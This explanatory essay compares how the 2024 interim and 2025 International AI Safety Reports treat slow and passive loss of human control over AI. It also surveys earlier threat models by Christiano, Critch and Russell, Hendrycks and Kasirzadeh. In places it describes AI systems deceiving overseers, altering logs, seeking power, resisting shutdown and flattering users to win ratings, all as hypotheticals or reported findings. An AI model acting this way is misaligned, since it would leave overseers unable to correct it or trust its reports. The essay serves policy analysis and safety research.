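# Gradual and passive loss of control in the 2024 interim and 2025 International AI Safety Reports

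## What are the reports, and what is a slow loss of control?

The International AI Safety Reports are government-backed reviews of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs them. The project began in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, where the countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a shared account of what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), or Interim Report, appeared in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or 2025 Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. A second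 full edition, the 2026 Report, followed in February 2026.

Seventy-five experts contributed to the Interim Report, 96 to the 2025 Report and more than 100 to the 2026 Report. For each edition, a writing group of researchers drafted the text, and senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel commented on it. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the panel's members, and the OECD joined them for the 2025 edition. The UK government supplied much of the secretariat. Bengio writes in his forewords that the government also agreed to leave the scientists complete independence.

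The reports summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and which technical methods might reduce those risks. They do not recommend policies. They also exclude narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a few similar ones, except where evidence about narrow systems helps to explain general ones. This exclusion matters for slow loss of control because many of the common examples in older literature are narrow systems, such as trading algorithms, recommendation feeds and medical software.

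Both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report sort risks into three categories. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, for example through fake content, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions cover harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks are broad societal effects of deployment that go beyond the capabilities of any individual model, such as job losses, market concentration and damage to privacy. EU law uses the phrase "systemic risk" in a different sense. Both reports class loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliable products and bias. This category is a slightly odd fit for a slow loss of control, in which every system might do exactly what its owner asked.

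### Two ways to lose control

The 2025 Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. Oversight means monitoring what the system does while being able to intervene. Loss of control happens when one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A runaway program that engineers shut down the same afternoon does not meet this definition, because they had a way to regain control.

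People can lose control of AI systems in two ways. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to switch off. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and let oversight lapse, though no system undermines it.

Suppose a benefits agency installs a system that decides claims. Officials check every decision at first, then one in ten, then only those that claimants appeal. After some years, nobody on the staff could decide a claim without the system. The system has not hidden anything or resisted anyone, so any loss of control is passive. If the system had altered its logs so that officials saw only decisions they would approve of, the loss would be active. A single agency could hire new staff and start again. People who worry about passive loss of control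 have in mind the same drift across many institutions at once, with each relying on the others' systems.

The distinction is older than the 2025 Report. A week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper to inform it, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, with a note that the paper did not represent government policy. The paper listed two factors that could contribute to loss of control. People might increasingly hand over important decisions and find them hard to take back, or AI systems might actively seek influence at people's expense. The two can work together, since a system that already holds a lot of delegated power needs to seize less. The paper described a handover to *misaligned* systems, whose behaviour conflicts with human intentions or values, whereas passive loss of control in the 2025 Report requires only delegation and lapsed oversight.

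Loss of control also had its own roundtable at the summit, led by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. According to the UK government's summary, AI systems at that time were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan over time. These limits are reassuring about active loss of control but much less so about passive loss of control, since people can rely too heavily on a system that cannot plan at all.

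### Speed and mechanism

The terms "gradual" and "passive" often appear together but describe different things. Gradual loss of control builds up over time, while "active" and "passive" describe how control is lost. A loss of control can be gradual or not, and active or passive, which gives four combinations. Two texts from before the reports together provide an example of each. The active examples come from *What failure looks like* (2019), an online essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The passive examples come from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

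| | Active: systems undermine control | Passive: people delegate and oversight lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | During a war or a serious cyberattack, many influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended, and the failures cascade | Two largely automated militaries turn a false alarm into a war before anyone can find the cause |
| Gradual | Influence-seeking systems gain ground legally or by manipulation, until leaders find that their orders have no effect | People hand one function after another to AI for convenience and lose the know-how to take them back |

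The military example is hard to place in the grid because it combines a gradual handover of control with a sudden catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe officials giving up control step by step over years, with each step a reasonable response to the fear that an enemy's machines will react faster. Then one system wrongly detects an attack, and the war is over before people understand how it began. Anyone who asks whether a scenario is fast or slow therefore has to say which part of it they mean.

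The nearest real event in the sudden, passive cell is the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell (2023) describe in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though none of them was resisting anyone. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, so the crash illustrates the mechanism but does not meet the 2025 Report's definition of loss of control.

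Researchers had already tried to separate speed from mechanism. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) drew a grid that crossed fast or slow AI progress with one or many AI-enabled powers. He asked readers not to dwell on the speed, because he thought the process he was describing could happen at either speed.

### The slow-failure arguments

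By the time the Interim Report appeared, a small literature already argued that humanity could lose control without a dramatic takeover. None of it reports an experiment on such a process. The writers reason from stories, from analogies with markets and ecosystems, and in one case from systems analysis, so what they can establish is that a path is coherent, and much less how likely it is. Six elements recur, with different weight in different texts:

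1. AI systems optimise measurable proxies for what people want.
2. Competition pushes people to delegate more than they otherwise would.
3. People lose the skills they would need to manage without AI.
4. Responsibility disperses until no one in particular is accountable.
5. No single decisive event marks the loss.
6. Something prevents people from reversing the process once they notice it.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as profit for value to customers or complaint figures for public safety. Christiano's argument in *What failure looks like* begins by comparing persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error fails for the second task because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous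 scale, so it improves persuasion far faster than it improves help. Institutions then use ever stronger tools to pursue measurable versions of their goals, and the measures diverge from what they were meant to track. A police force that optimises reported safety ends up suppressing complaints. Legislators produce laws that seem to address problems, and eventually undermine the public's ability to perceive the problems at all.

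For a while, people notice flaws in the measures and fix them. Christiano expects this work to become too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it too, and the automated system pursues another easily measured target. A reader who believes that institutions can keep fixing bad metrics, as they do now with mixed success, may accept everything before this step and still reject the conclusion. Christiano grants that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could argue in good faith about whether the goals of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

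Christiano also draws no firm line between passive and active loss of control, a distinction introduced after his essay. In *What failure looks like*, the slow failure already involves manipulation and deception that improve through trial and error, though no system has to seek power. The second half of the essay adds systems that do seek influence, which can push a world already weakened by bad proxies into rapid collapse. Christiano sees no clear boundary between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

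Competition is the main cause of the loss of control in Critch's account. His central story, the Production Web, starts with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and it spreads because firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, close deals faster with one another than with human-run firms, and they eventually form a self-sufficient network. Regulators cannot follow what the network does. It eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

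Critch then retells the story with the order changed to show that the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and governments adapt and keep up for longer. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others keep going, and the straggler soon catches up. So making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, may change little, because another company takes over its role.

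In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling of the Production Web, quality of life improves in almost every country during the handover, goods get cheaper, and many of those who lose their jobs receive generous severance. This makes the story more plausible, because few people have a reason to demand a halt in the years when it would be least disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same logic to companies and armies, and compare a firm that refuses AI to a clothing maker using hand looms among industrial ones. They call a failure to coordinate and stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

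That is a strong claim, and it assumes that competition always pushes safety standards in the same direction. Critch himself mentions policy research showing that races to the top and to the middle have also happened, and that competitive dynamics may differ between industries. In aviation and food safety, for example, regulators and customers punish companies that neglect safety. The Production Web scenario could happen only if such pressures failed nearly everywhere, or at least in enough countries that the strict ones fell behind.

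Organisations also delegate for reasons other than rivalry. The UK government paper points out that they already hand decisions to flawed systems because these are cheaper than human judgement or at least as effective, and because users trust them too much. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its outputs are always factually correct. The survey measured individuals' beliefs about chatbots, so it is not direct evidence that a ministry would stop checking its software, but it does illustrate how oversight can lapse without competition.

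Hendrycks and colleagues make the argument about skill most clearly in their passage on enfeeblement. They expect "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup. In their account, as problems grow more complex and AI systems more capable, people hand over more and more functions for convenience, and usually respond to trouble with AI by using more AI. With little to gain from learning, people stop acquiring knowledge, and society loses its understanding of how its own systems work. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. Unlike ants, people can set up training programmes to maintain their abilities. Whether they keep up skills they rarely use depends partly on whether someone pays them to, which Hendrycks and colleagues say little about in the passage.

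Hendrycks and colleagues discuss enfeeblement in their chapter on the AI race, and the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than people in a separate chapter on "rogue AIs". So although they describe an outcome in which humanity is no longer in effective control, they separate it from what most readers would look up under "loss of control".

Critch and Russell organise *TASRA* around dispersed responsibility. The first question in their decision tree for societal harms is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they class the harm as "diffusion of responsibility" and do not go on to ask what the creators expected or intended. Besides the Production Web, they give the example of a freely available algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers, each acting sensibly from its own point of view, use it to reject applicants.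 Some of those applicants, out of work, turn to theft. Police use the same predictions to choose suspects, and the resulting arrests appear to confirm the algorithm. In his earlier essay, Critch had concluded that one can give every system better preferences or ease the competitive pressure between them, and that society probably needs both.

On this point, writers on slow failure differ most from the view of risk as malfunction. In their scenarios, an investigator could examine every component, find it working, and still be unable to explain the harm.

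Loss of control can happen without a decisive event in two quite different ways. In one, the slow failure that Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many sense a problem, but incomes keep rising and educated opinion stays divided.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the idea its fullest philosophical treatment and also changes it. She says the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible decline, tends to treat such a catastrophe as a single decisive event, as Toby Ord, a leading writer on the subject, does. She calls the usual view of AI takeover the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an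 irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and the infringement of rights worsen one another. This scenario differs from passive loss of control because a final trigger brings an abrupt end to the slow build-up, and because much of the damage comes from people who misuse AI, including criminals and surveillance states, rather than from officials who stop checking. Accumulative risk therefore belongs in the gradual row of the table but doesn't fit neatly into either column. A figure caption in the 2025 Report mentions "decisive" and "accumulative" scenarios as a related distinction and pairs them with "sudden" and "gradual", which keeps the contrast in speed but leaves out most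 of the causal argument.

Researchers usually treat existential and social risks as separate, with different experts for each. Kasirzadeh argues that the interesting question is how existential risks grow out of social ones. An official report that gives each risk its own chapter can cover everything that contributes to an accumulative catastrophe without describing the catastrophe itself.

The texts give different reasons why people could not simply turn back. According to Christiano, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Critch adds a legal obstacle. American antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and the Production Web supplies them with cheap goods, so a court would struggle to find any harm. By the time the harm is plain, the automated companies meet people's basic needs, and no one can stop them without endangering those needs. In the enfeeblement passage,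 people have lost the know-how they would need. The UK government paper says that as economic production depends more on AI systems, maintaining or restoring human control becomes more expensive, and extracting the AI from systems that nobody fully understands becomes riskier.

Most of these are reasons why reversal would be difficult and damaging, not proof that it is impossible. In the best ending Critch and Russell describe for the Production Web, people do shut it down, though this causes decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. Their comparison with older industries also suggests that reversal may be possible. They observe that fossil fuel companies are very hard to regulate and that tobacco companies were so "for many years", which implies that the tobacco companies' resistance eventually weakened. One of the least settled points in the argument is how irreversible the loss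 of control has to be. If turning back only becomes more damaging with time, passive loss of control is a problem of acting early, but if at some point people could not turn back however much harm they accepted, it meets the 2025 Report's test of having no clear path to regaining control.

### The people in both literatures

Some of the people who wrote about these ideas were also involved in the reports. Christiano was a senior adviser to the Interim Report until he took a post at the US AI Safety Institute, and Stuart Russell was a senior adviser to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. Mantas Mazeika, one of the three writers of the enfeeblement passage, was in the writing group for both. His co-author Dan Hendrycks received special thanks in the Interim Report, and Kasirzadeh contributed to the 2026 Report.

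The British discussion paper, published before the first meeting at Bletchley, is a second link between online essays and the reports. It warns that AI systems might steer society against its long-term interests without any developer intending this, and cites the essays by Christiano and Critch in a footnote. Four of the eight outside experts the paper names as reviewers later worked on the Interim Report: Bengio as chair, and Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid as senior advisers.

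A shared contributor shows that the drafters had access to an idea, but not who argued for which sentence. Both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report state that the text does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. Other researchers did not necessarily see the two literatures as one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how AI might lead to human extinction, lists the 2025 Report among related works for its treatment of biological and chemical attacks and of loss of control. It lists "gradual disempowerment", a newer name for humanity slowly losing control of politics, the economy and culture, as a separate entry and draws no connection between the two.

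## How did the 2024 interim report describe slow loss of control?

The Interim Report's section on loss of control covers the slow form only in part of one sentence in the opening summary box and in one paragraph of about 110 words. The section does not name this form or describe the process as gradual, and the report does not use the labels "active" and "passive" for loss of control. Most of the section is about AI agents, systems that can interact with the world autonomously, plan ahead and pursue goals. It begins with the growing interest in building such agents and the hope among some researchers and companies that agents will one day carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight. The report traces worries about controlling such machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about them in the 1950s and 1960s.

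### What counts as losing control

The summary box describes loss of control as a possible future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. This definition can include passive loss of control because it leaves open why society cannot act. An agent might defeat every attempt to stop it, or a country might depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. The words "even if" also mean that the harm does not have to be obvious. The public might see the damage but be unable to respond, or it might never agree that there is any damage, as in Christiano's slow failure.

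The word "agents" narrows the definition. A system that decides benefit claims need not plan ahead or pursue goals, so the definition might not cover a country full of such systems where nobody is left who could do the work. The executive summary uses "systems" where the box uses "agents", which would cover this case. But it also links the danger to efforts to build autonomous AI, so a reader would still picture an agent.

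The interim report also defines an AI system as controllable when people can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. This definition fits slow loss of control less well, because it depends on what people are able to do, and passive loss of control begins when people stop doing things they could still do. If officials no longer check a benefits system's decisions, the system will still follow any instruction they give it, so it remains controllable in this sense. But the agency no longer has the staff who would know which instruction to give. The report's glossary has no entry for control, loss of control or oversight.

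The box attributes loss of control to a combination of social and technical factors and gives two examples: pressure to delegate decisions to AI systems, and the limits of existing techniques for influencing what those systems do. Listing delegation first gives it some prominence, but the word "combination" makes it one part of a joint cause. The box does not specify whether delegation alone could lead to loss of control if the systems behaved exactly as their developers intended.

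Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Frontier AI* paper had been more explicit, giving the handover of decisions about 240 words under its own heading. It named psychological causes of over-reliance, including automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much and discount evidence against them. It also compared the handover to climate change, which is hard to stop even when many people recognise that it is happening. The Bletchley roundtable on loss of control touched on the subject too. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), there are decisions that people should not hand to an AI system at all, and society needs to work out how to avoid over-reliance.

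The loss-of-control section of the Interim Report has no separate heading for delegation and no climate comparison. It also does not mention decisions that people should keep for themselves, though listing them would have come close to recommending policy, which the reports avoid.

### The paragraph on delegation

The 2024 interim report says the risk of losing control could grow if people entrust AI systems with increasingly critical responsibilities. It does not predict that they will, but it says that without intervention, economic pressure may favour automation despite its possible harms. It adds that over-reliance on agents would make oversight harder, and that automating government, military and judicial decisions might heighten concerns about AI's influence on important choices.

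The interim report's argument for passive loss of control is incomplete. Economic pressure explains why people would hand over decisions to AI, and over-reliance helps explain why they would stop checking them. The report would also need to explain why a ministry or an army that noticed the problem could not take its decisions back. Its sentence on government, the military and the courts ends with concerns about AI's influence, which is a much weaker outcome than loss of control. For example, a judge who follows a risk score too readily is under its influence but can still stop using it.

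The phrase about the absence of intervention also implies that taxes, regulation or professional rules could hold automation back, in which case the whole process depends on whether governments use them. The interim report could not pursue this because its chapter on reducing risks was limited to technical methods, although it acknowledges there that political, legal and social measures are equally important.

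The paragraph cites seven works without reporting a finding from any of them. For economic pressure, it cites Erik Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022), which the report cites again in the section on jobs to support the possibility that AI displaces workers faster than new work appears. For government decisions, it cites Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020) on automated decision-making in the public sector, and Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) on human control and discretion. For the courts, it cites Taylor (2023) on criminal sentencing, and for military and diplomatic decisions, it cites Rivera and colleagues (2024) on the risk of escalation from language models. It does not cite the essays by Christiano and Critch, which the British paper had cited for the same idea.

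The claim about over-reliance and oversight rests on a single source, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). This book-length survey of agents that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf was written mostly by staff at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. In the introduction, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues discuss dependence mainly as a person's dependence on a product. They warn that assistants that speak fluently, seem human and can take over many tasks may lead users to depend on them in unhealthy ways, and they argue that relationships with assistants should preserve users' autonomy.

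A ministry that cannot function without an AI assistant is in a different position from a person who relies on one. The ministry has auditors and a budget for alternatives, but it may also have a long contract and no staff left who know the old procedure. Evidence about individual users therefore does not apply to institutions without further argument.

Gabriel and colleagues also point out that existing evaluations tend to examine the model alone, so they can miss what happens when people use it within a larger social system. They call for research on human–AI interaction and on effects across society. This gap matters a great deal for passive loss of control, because a model could pass every test of its own behaviour while the people around it stopped checking its work. The drafters do not make this point in the loss-of-control section.

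The delegation paragraph ends with what the interim report presents as a more extreme case, although it involves neither delegation nor a lapse of oversight. Some people, the report says, have stated an interest in developing uncontrolled agents on purpose. It cites a survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which discusses this in its chapter on malicious use. The survey's examples include ChaosGPT, an open-source project that turned GPT-4 into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", and the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who has argued that people should not resist succession by AI. The survey's passage on enfeeblement, the loss of skills through dependence, would have directly supported the paragraph's opening sentence, but the report does not cite the survey there.

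### Space and evidence

The interim report discusses four risk factors for loss of control. Delegation takes up about a sixth of the discussion and is covered third, although it comes first in the summary box.

| Risk factor | Approximate length | Works cited | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-gaming: systems achieve their objectives in unintended ways | 210 words | 8 | Widely used chatbots shift their stated views towards the user's and get better feedback |
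| Power-seeking: agents gather resources and avoid being switched off | 250 words | 13 | Mathematical models, early experiments and case studies of deception |
| Delegation of critical responsibilities | 110 words | 7 | No specific finding |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion | 100 words | 3 | References to fuller discussions in other sections |

The passage on dangerous capabilities is the shortest, but those capabilities get whole sections elsewhere, so length alone is a poor guide to emphasis. A clearer difference is that the interim report weighs evidence for and against the technical worries. On power-seeking, it describes mathematical models in which many idealised agents resist interference, because staying active and holding resources help with almost any goal. It also notes that most of these models give the agent a randomly chosen goal, while real developers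 have substantial influence over what their systems pursue. It judges the evidence from more realistic settings to be weak.

The interim report also says that more capable AI systems can find more ways to game an objective, but that some recent systems have been easier to control because of better training and oversight tools. It concludes that it is unclear whether AI will become more or less controllable as it advances.

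The 2024 interim report does not weigh the arguments for and against worrying about delegation. A sceptic could have said that hospitals and ministries audit their software, keep fallback procedures and answer to courts and voters. Someone worried about slow failure could have replied that these checks also cost money and may lapse too. Without these arguments, a policymaker would learn from the report that delegation could matter, but not what evidence would make it more or less worrying.

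Part of the explanation may be that researchers studying power-seeking and objective-gaming had theorems and experiments to offer, while writers on slow failure mostly had stories and analogies. The group also had only about six months, and Bengio's closing note explains that it had to leave out many important issues or cover them only briefly. His two examples of topics that needed more detail in the next edition are unequal access to AI and AI's environmental impact, not delegation.

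### The computer-virus analogy

The interim report argues that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. As an analogy, it notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers and are nearly impossible to eradicate, yet the internet has not collapsed. It cites Peter Denning's 1989 article *The Internet Worm*.

The analogy works as a counterexample to the idea that anything uncontrolled and irreversible must end in disaster, and the interim report claims little more than that. It also suits one of the dangers the report has just described, in which agents copy themselves and adapt without human help.

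The computer virus analogy is a poor guide to institutions that depend on AI. Almost everyone wants to be rid of a virus, and companies pay for software that removes it. The internet keeps running after the virus is gone because other programs carry the traffic. But when an AI system pays benefits or balances a power grid, removing it stops that work.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this problem in their discussion of infrastructure. Once AI systems are embedded in power grids or the internet, they argue, many people may not accept the less reliable service that would come with being able to switch them off easily. Critch and Russell describe the same difficulty in their Production Web. Recovery also differs from wiping an infected computer and restoring a backup, because an agency cannot restore the staff it let go ten years ago.

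None of this proves that dependence leads to catastrophe. Many banks still run on decades-old software that few programmers understand and that would be risky to replace, and they manage, though at some expense. This analogy would have suited the report better because it involves dependence, and it lends some support to the report's conclusion. But old banking software does much the same job every year, while people may keep handing new kinds of decisions to AI systems that are also changing.

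The rest of the passage on consequences is about agents. The interim report mentions hypothetical scenarios in which highly advanced agents cause catastrophic harm, especially if people get in the way of their goals, and cites Critch and Russell among others. In most of the Production Web story, however, nobody gets in anyone's way. The companies become harmful because they no longer have a commercial incentive to protect human well-being, and armed conflict with them breaks out only in one of the worst endings. The report then says that researchers often imagine the harm as coming from capabilities such as hacking and persuasion, and it no longer discusses delegation.

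The 2024 interim report calls loss-of-control scenarios hypothetical because current AI systems do not exhibit them. Examining the systems is a reasonable way to test for an agent that escapes human control by hacking, but a test for passive loss of control would have to examine ministries and companies to see whether they could still do without their AI systems.

### Which elements of slow failure are present?

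Of the six elements that recur in the slow-failure arguments, the interim report explains proxies best. A chatbot that agrees with its users earns better ratings whether or not they are right, so it learns to agree. But these ratings are a proxy used to train a single system, whereas Christiano was concerned with the targets of whole institutions.

In its description of slow loss of control, the Interim Report refers to competition only as "economic pressures" and does not mention the fear of falling behind rivals, which is central for Critch and for Hendrycks and colleagues. Elsewhere, the report discusses rivalry between AI developers as a reason to neglect safety, but developers do not decide whether a ministry hands over its decisions to AI.

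The loss-of-control section does not mention lost skills. It mentions over-reliance, which is related, but people can rely too much on a system and still know how to do the job themselves. The section also omits dispersed responsibility, although the report includes the difficulty of assigning legal liability among its cross-cutting risk factors. Nor does the section suggest that control might be lost without a decisive event. The closest wording is "increasingly", in the phrase about critical responsibilities.

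The interim report only partly addresses whether loss of control could be reversed. It defines loss of control as a situation in which society cannot constrain AI even when the harm is clear, and its analogy with computer viruses shows how software can spread too widely to be recalled. Neither point explains why a government could not take back decisions it had freely handed over to AI.

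## What did the 2025 report mean by passive loss of control?

The 2025 Report gave slow loss of control a name, put it in a diagram, and explained how it might happen in a paragraph of about 120 words. That is only slightly longer than the interim report's paragraph on delegation, although the loss-of-control section grew from about 1,500 words to about 3,700. The paragraph contains nearly everything the 2025 Report says on the subject, so its exact wording matters.

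### How oversight lapses

The 2025 Report describes two ways oversight can lapse in passive loss of control. Either the AI system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee, or people stop checking them because they strongly trust the system and are not required to check.

The opacity route covers two situations, since the decisions may fail to "allow for or incentivise" oversight. Oversight is impossible if a system settles thousands of transactions before a supervisor could read one. It is possible but hardly worth the trouble if the supervisor would need a week to work through each decision. In the second situation, an organisation can still later decide to pay for the checking.

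The trust route requires both strong trust and no duty to check. If an auditor trusts a system completely but must still inspect fifty of its decisions every month, oversight continues. A legal duty to check would therefore block this route, at least formally. But the paragraph also cites research on automation bias, and people who are required to check a system may still not pay attention.

The paragraph's last point is that competition can lead companies or governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose, for instance to stay ahead in a race. People who see the danger might therefore go ahead anyway. Each of five rival firms might prefer that all five keep people in charge but still automate because it expects the others to. The interim report had mentioned only "economic pressures", which is vaguer but also broader, since it covers a public agency that has no rivals and automates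 to save money.

In the 2025 Report, competition affects how much people delegate, and is not a third way for oversight to fail. Later summaries blur this distinction. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 lists competition alongside opacity and automation bias as a possible cause of passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) instead uses competition and trust to explain why people delegate, with complexity or opacity then making oversight "impractical or impossible". On that reading, people could not passively lose control of a simple, transparent system that they had merely stopped checking, although they could under the 2025 Report's wording.

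The paragraph does not describe how long any of this takes. The word "fast" refers to individual decisions, not to the handover, which could take a month or thirty years. The 2025 Report therefore does not define passive loss of control as gradual, although writers often treat it that way.

### A diagram with three outcomes

A diagram in the 2025 Report sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine human control. If they don't, the loss is passive. If they do, the loss is active, and it is classed as intentional if someone designed or instructed the systems to undermine control, and unintentional otherwise.

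Both questions are about what AI systems do and who told them to do it. The passive category covers every case where the answer to the first question is no, and the diagram does not divide it further. It has no branch for people who give up control on purpose without any system resisting them, as a parliament would if it passed a law making an AI system's rulings final, with no appeal or human review. The 2025 Report does discuss people who want to cede control, but in its scenario they instruct a system to resist interference and ignore later requests, which puts them on the active side.

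According to the caption, researchers have no standard terminology for these scenarios, and later usage supports this. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from rapid "self-exfiltration", in which a system copies itself out of its developer's computers, to more gradual disempowerment. Because speed and mechanism change together along this range, it has no obvious place for a slow active loss or a quick passive one.

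According to the caption, researchers had so far focused mostly on active, unintentional loss of control. A recent example is the review by Uuk and colleagues, published in October 2026. They assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and deliberately left out passive and delegated pathways. They explain that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. This may well be true, but the comparison leaves out dependence on a perfectly predictable system, which could also be very hard to recover from if nobody else can do the system's work.

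### The turn to active loss of control

Right after its paragraph on passive loss of control, the 2025 Report devotes the rest of the section to active scenarios because they are more commonly discussed. It gives two requirements for these scenarios. Future AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, and some of those systems would have to use them that way, either because someone had designed or told them to or because they were misaligned.

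Passive loss of control does not require an AI system to have special capabilities or to use them against people. The 2025 Report lists ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant, including deception, evading oversight, persuasion, autonomous replication and offensive hacking. Officials could stop checking a system that decides benefit claims even if it had none of these. It only has to be good enough, or cheap enough, for people to hand it the work. Officials can then lose track of its decisions even while it does exactly what they asked.

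This limits what a reader can infer from the rest of the section. For example, tests that find no sign of scheming are reassuring about active loss of control but don't show whether a ministry still checks its software. The body of the section distinguishes the two, stating that existing systems pose no meaningful risk of *active* loss of control. The executive summary omits this qualification and refers to a broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control at all.

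Passive loss of control could also make active loss of control possible for a less capable system, though the report does not spell this out. It explains that the capabilities a system would need to undermine control depend on its circumstances, such as whether it has access to critical infrastructure and how well people oversee it. With better oversight, the system would need to be more capable. Officials who delegate more give a system more access, and officials who stop checking remove a safeguard, so both should lower the capabilities it would need. The British discussion paper of 2023 made a similar point, describing delegation and power-seeking as two factors that could work together.

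The active part of the section also discusses competition, but mainly as a problem among those who develop AI, whereas the passive paragraph covers its effect on organisations that use AI. In the active part, companies and countries accept larger risks to stay ahead and may not do enough to assess and reduce them.

### The remaining mentions and the sources

Outside the paragraph and the diagram, the loss-of-control section mentions the passive form only twice. In the passage on consequences, the 2025 Report says that researchers have described the pathways from active or passive loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". This applies equally to both forms, so it is no reason to take the passive form less seriously than the active one.

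The other mention comes near the end, in a paragraph on gaps in the evidence. The report calls for more work on AI capabilities, which capabilities would be dangerous, misalignment in current systems, when alignment becomes harder, and better mathematical models. It adds that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study". A research funder could turn the list into a programme on active loss of control, but would learn only that studies of the passive form are missing, not which ones to fund.

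The executive summary describes loss of control without using the word "passive". The glossary repeats the definitions of control, loss of control and control-undermining capabilities but has no entry for active or passive loss of control.

The 2025 Report supports the two routes in the passive paragraph by citing Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the taxonomy he wrote with Andrew Critch. Russell is one of the report's senior advisers. *Human Compatible* is mainly about making machines' objectives match human values, and the section cites it again for its joke that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, to illustrate why a system might resist being switched off.

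Critch and Russell's taxonomy is much closer to the subject. In its analysis of the Production Web, the gradual handover of control is only one step. People then cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop, and finally the automated companies no longer need them. The report's paragraph on passive loss of control covers the handover and adds more detail about why oversight lapses. It leaves out the later steps, which make extensive delegation irreversible, even though the drafters had cited the taxonomy that describes them.

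The citation for the remark about broad strokes lists four works. One is Kasirzadeh's paper, whose accumulative scenario ends in a triggered collapse rather than lapsed oversight. Another is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which makes an argument from evolution.

The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues is also among the four. The drafters cite it elsewhere in the section for a chatbot that threatened its users and for the view that people should not resist succession by AI. As in the interim report, they do not cite it where its passage on enfeeblement would help most, which here is the paragraph on passive loss of control.

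### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits officer spends seven hours a day, or 420 minutes, reviewing decisions that an AI system has drafted. She must sign each one before it takes effect, and a proper check takes about ten minutes. At first she receives 40 drafts a day and can spend 10.5 minutes on each. Her agency then cuts staff, and she receives 400 drafts a day, which leaves her 63 seconds for each, although the system and the claims have not changed.

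| Condition in the passive paragraph | 40 drafts a day | 400 drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| People have delegated important decisions | No, only the drafting | In practice yes, although she signs every decision |
| Decisions are too opaque or complex to oversee | No | No, each file is as clear as before |
| Decisions are too fast to oversee | No | Yes, for one officer |
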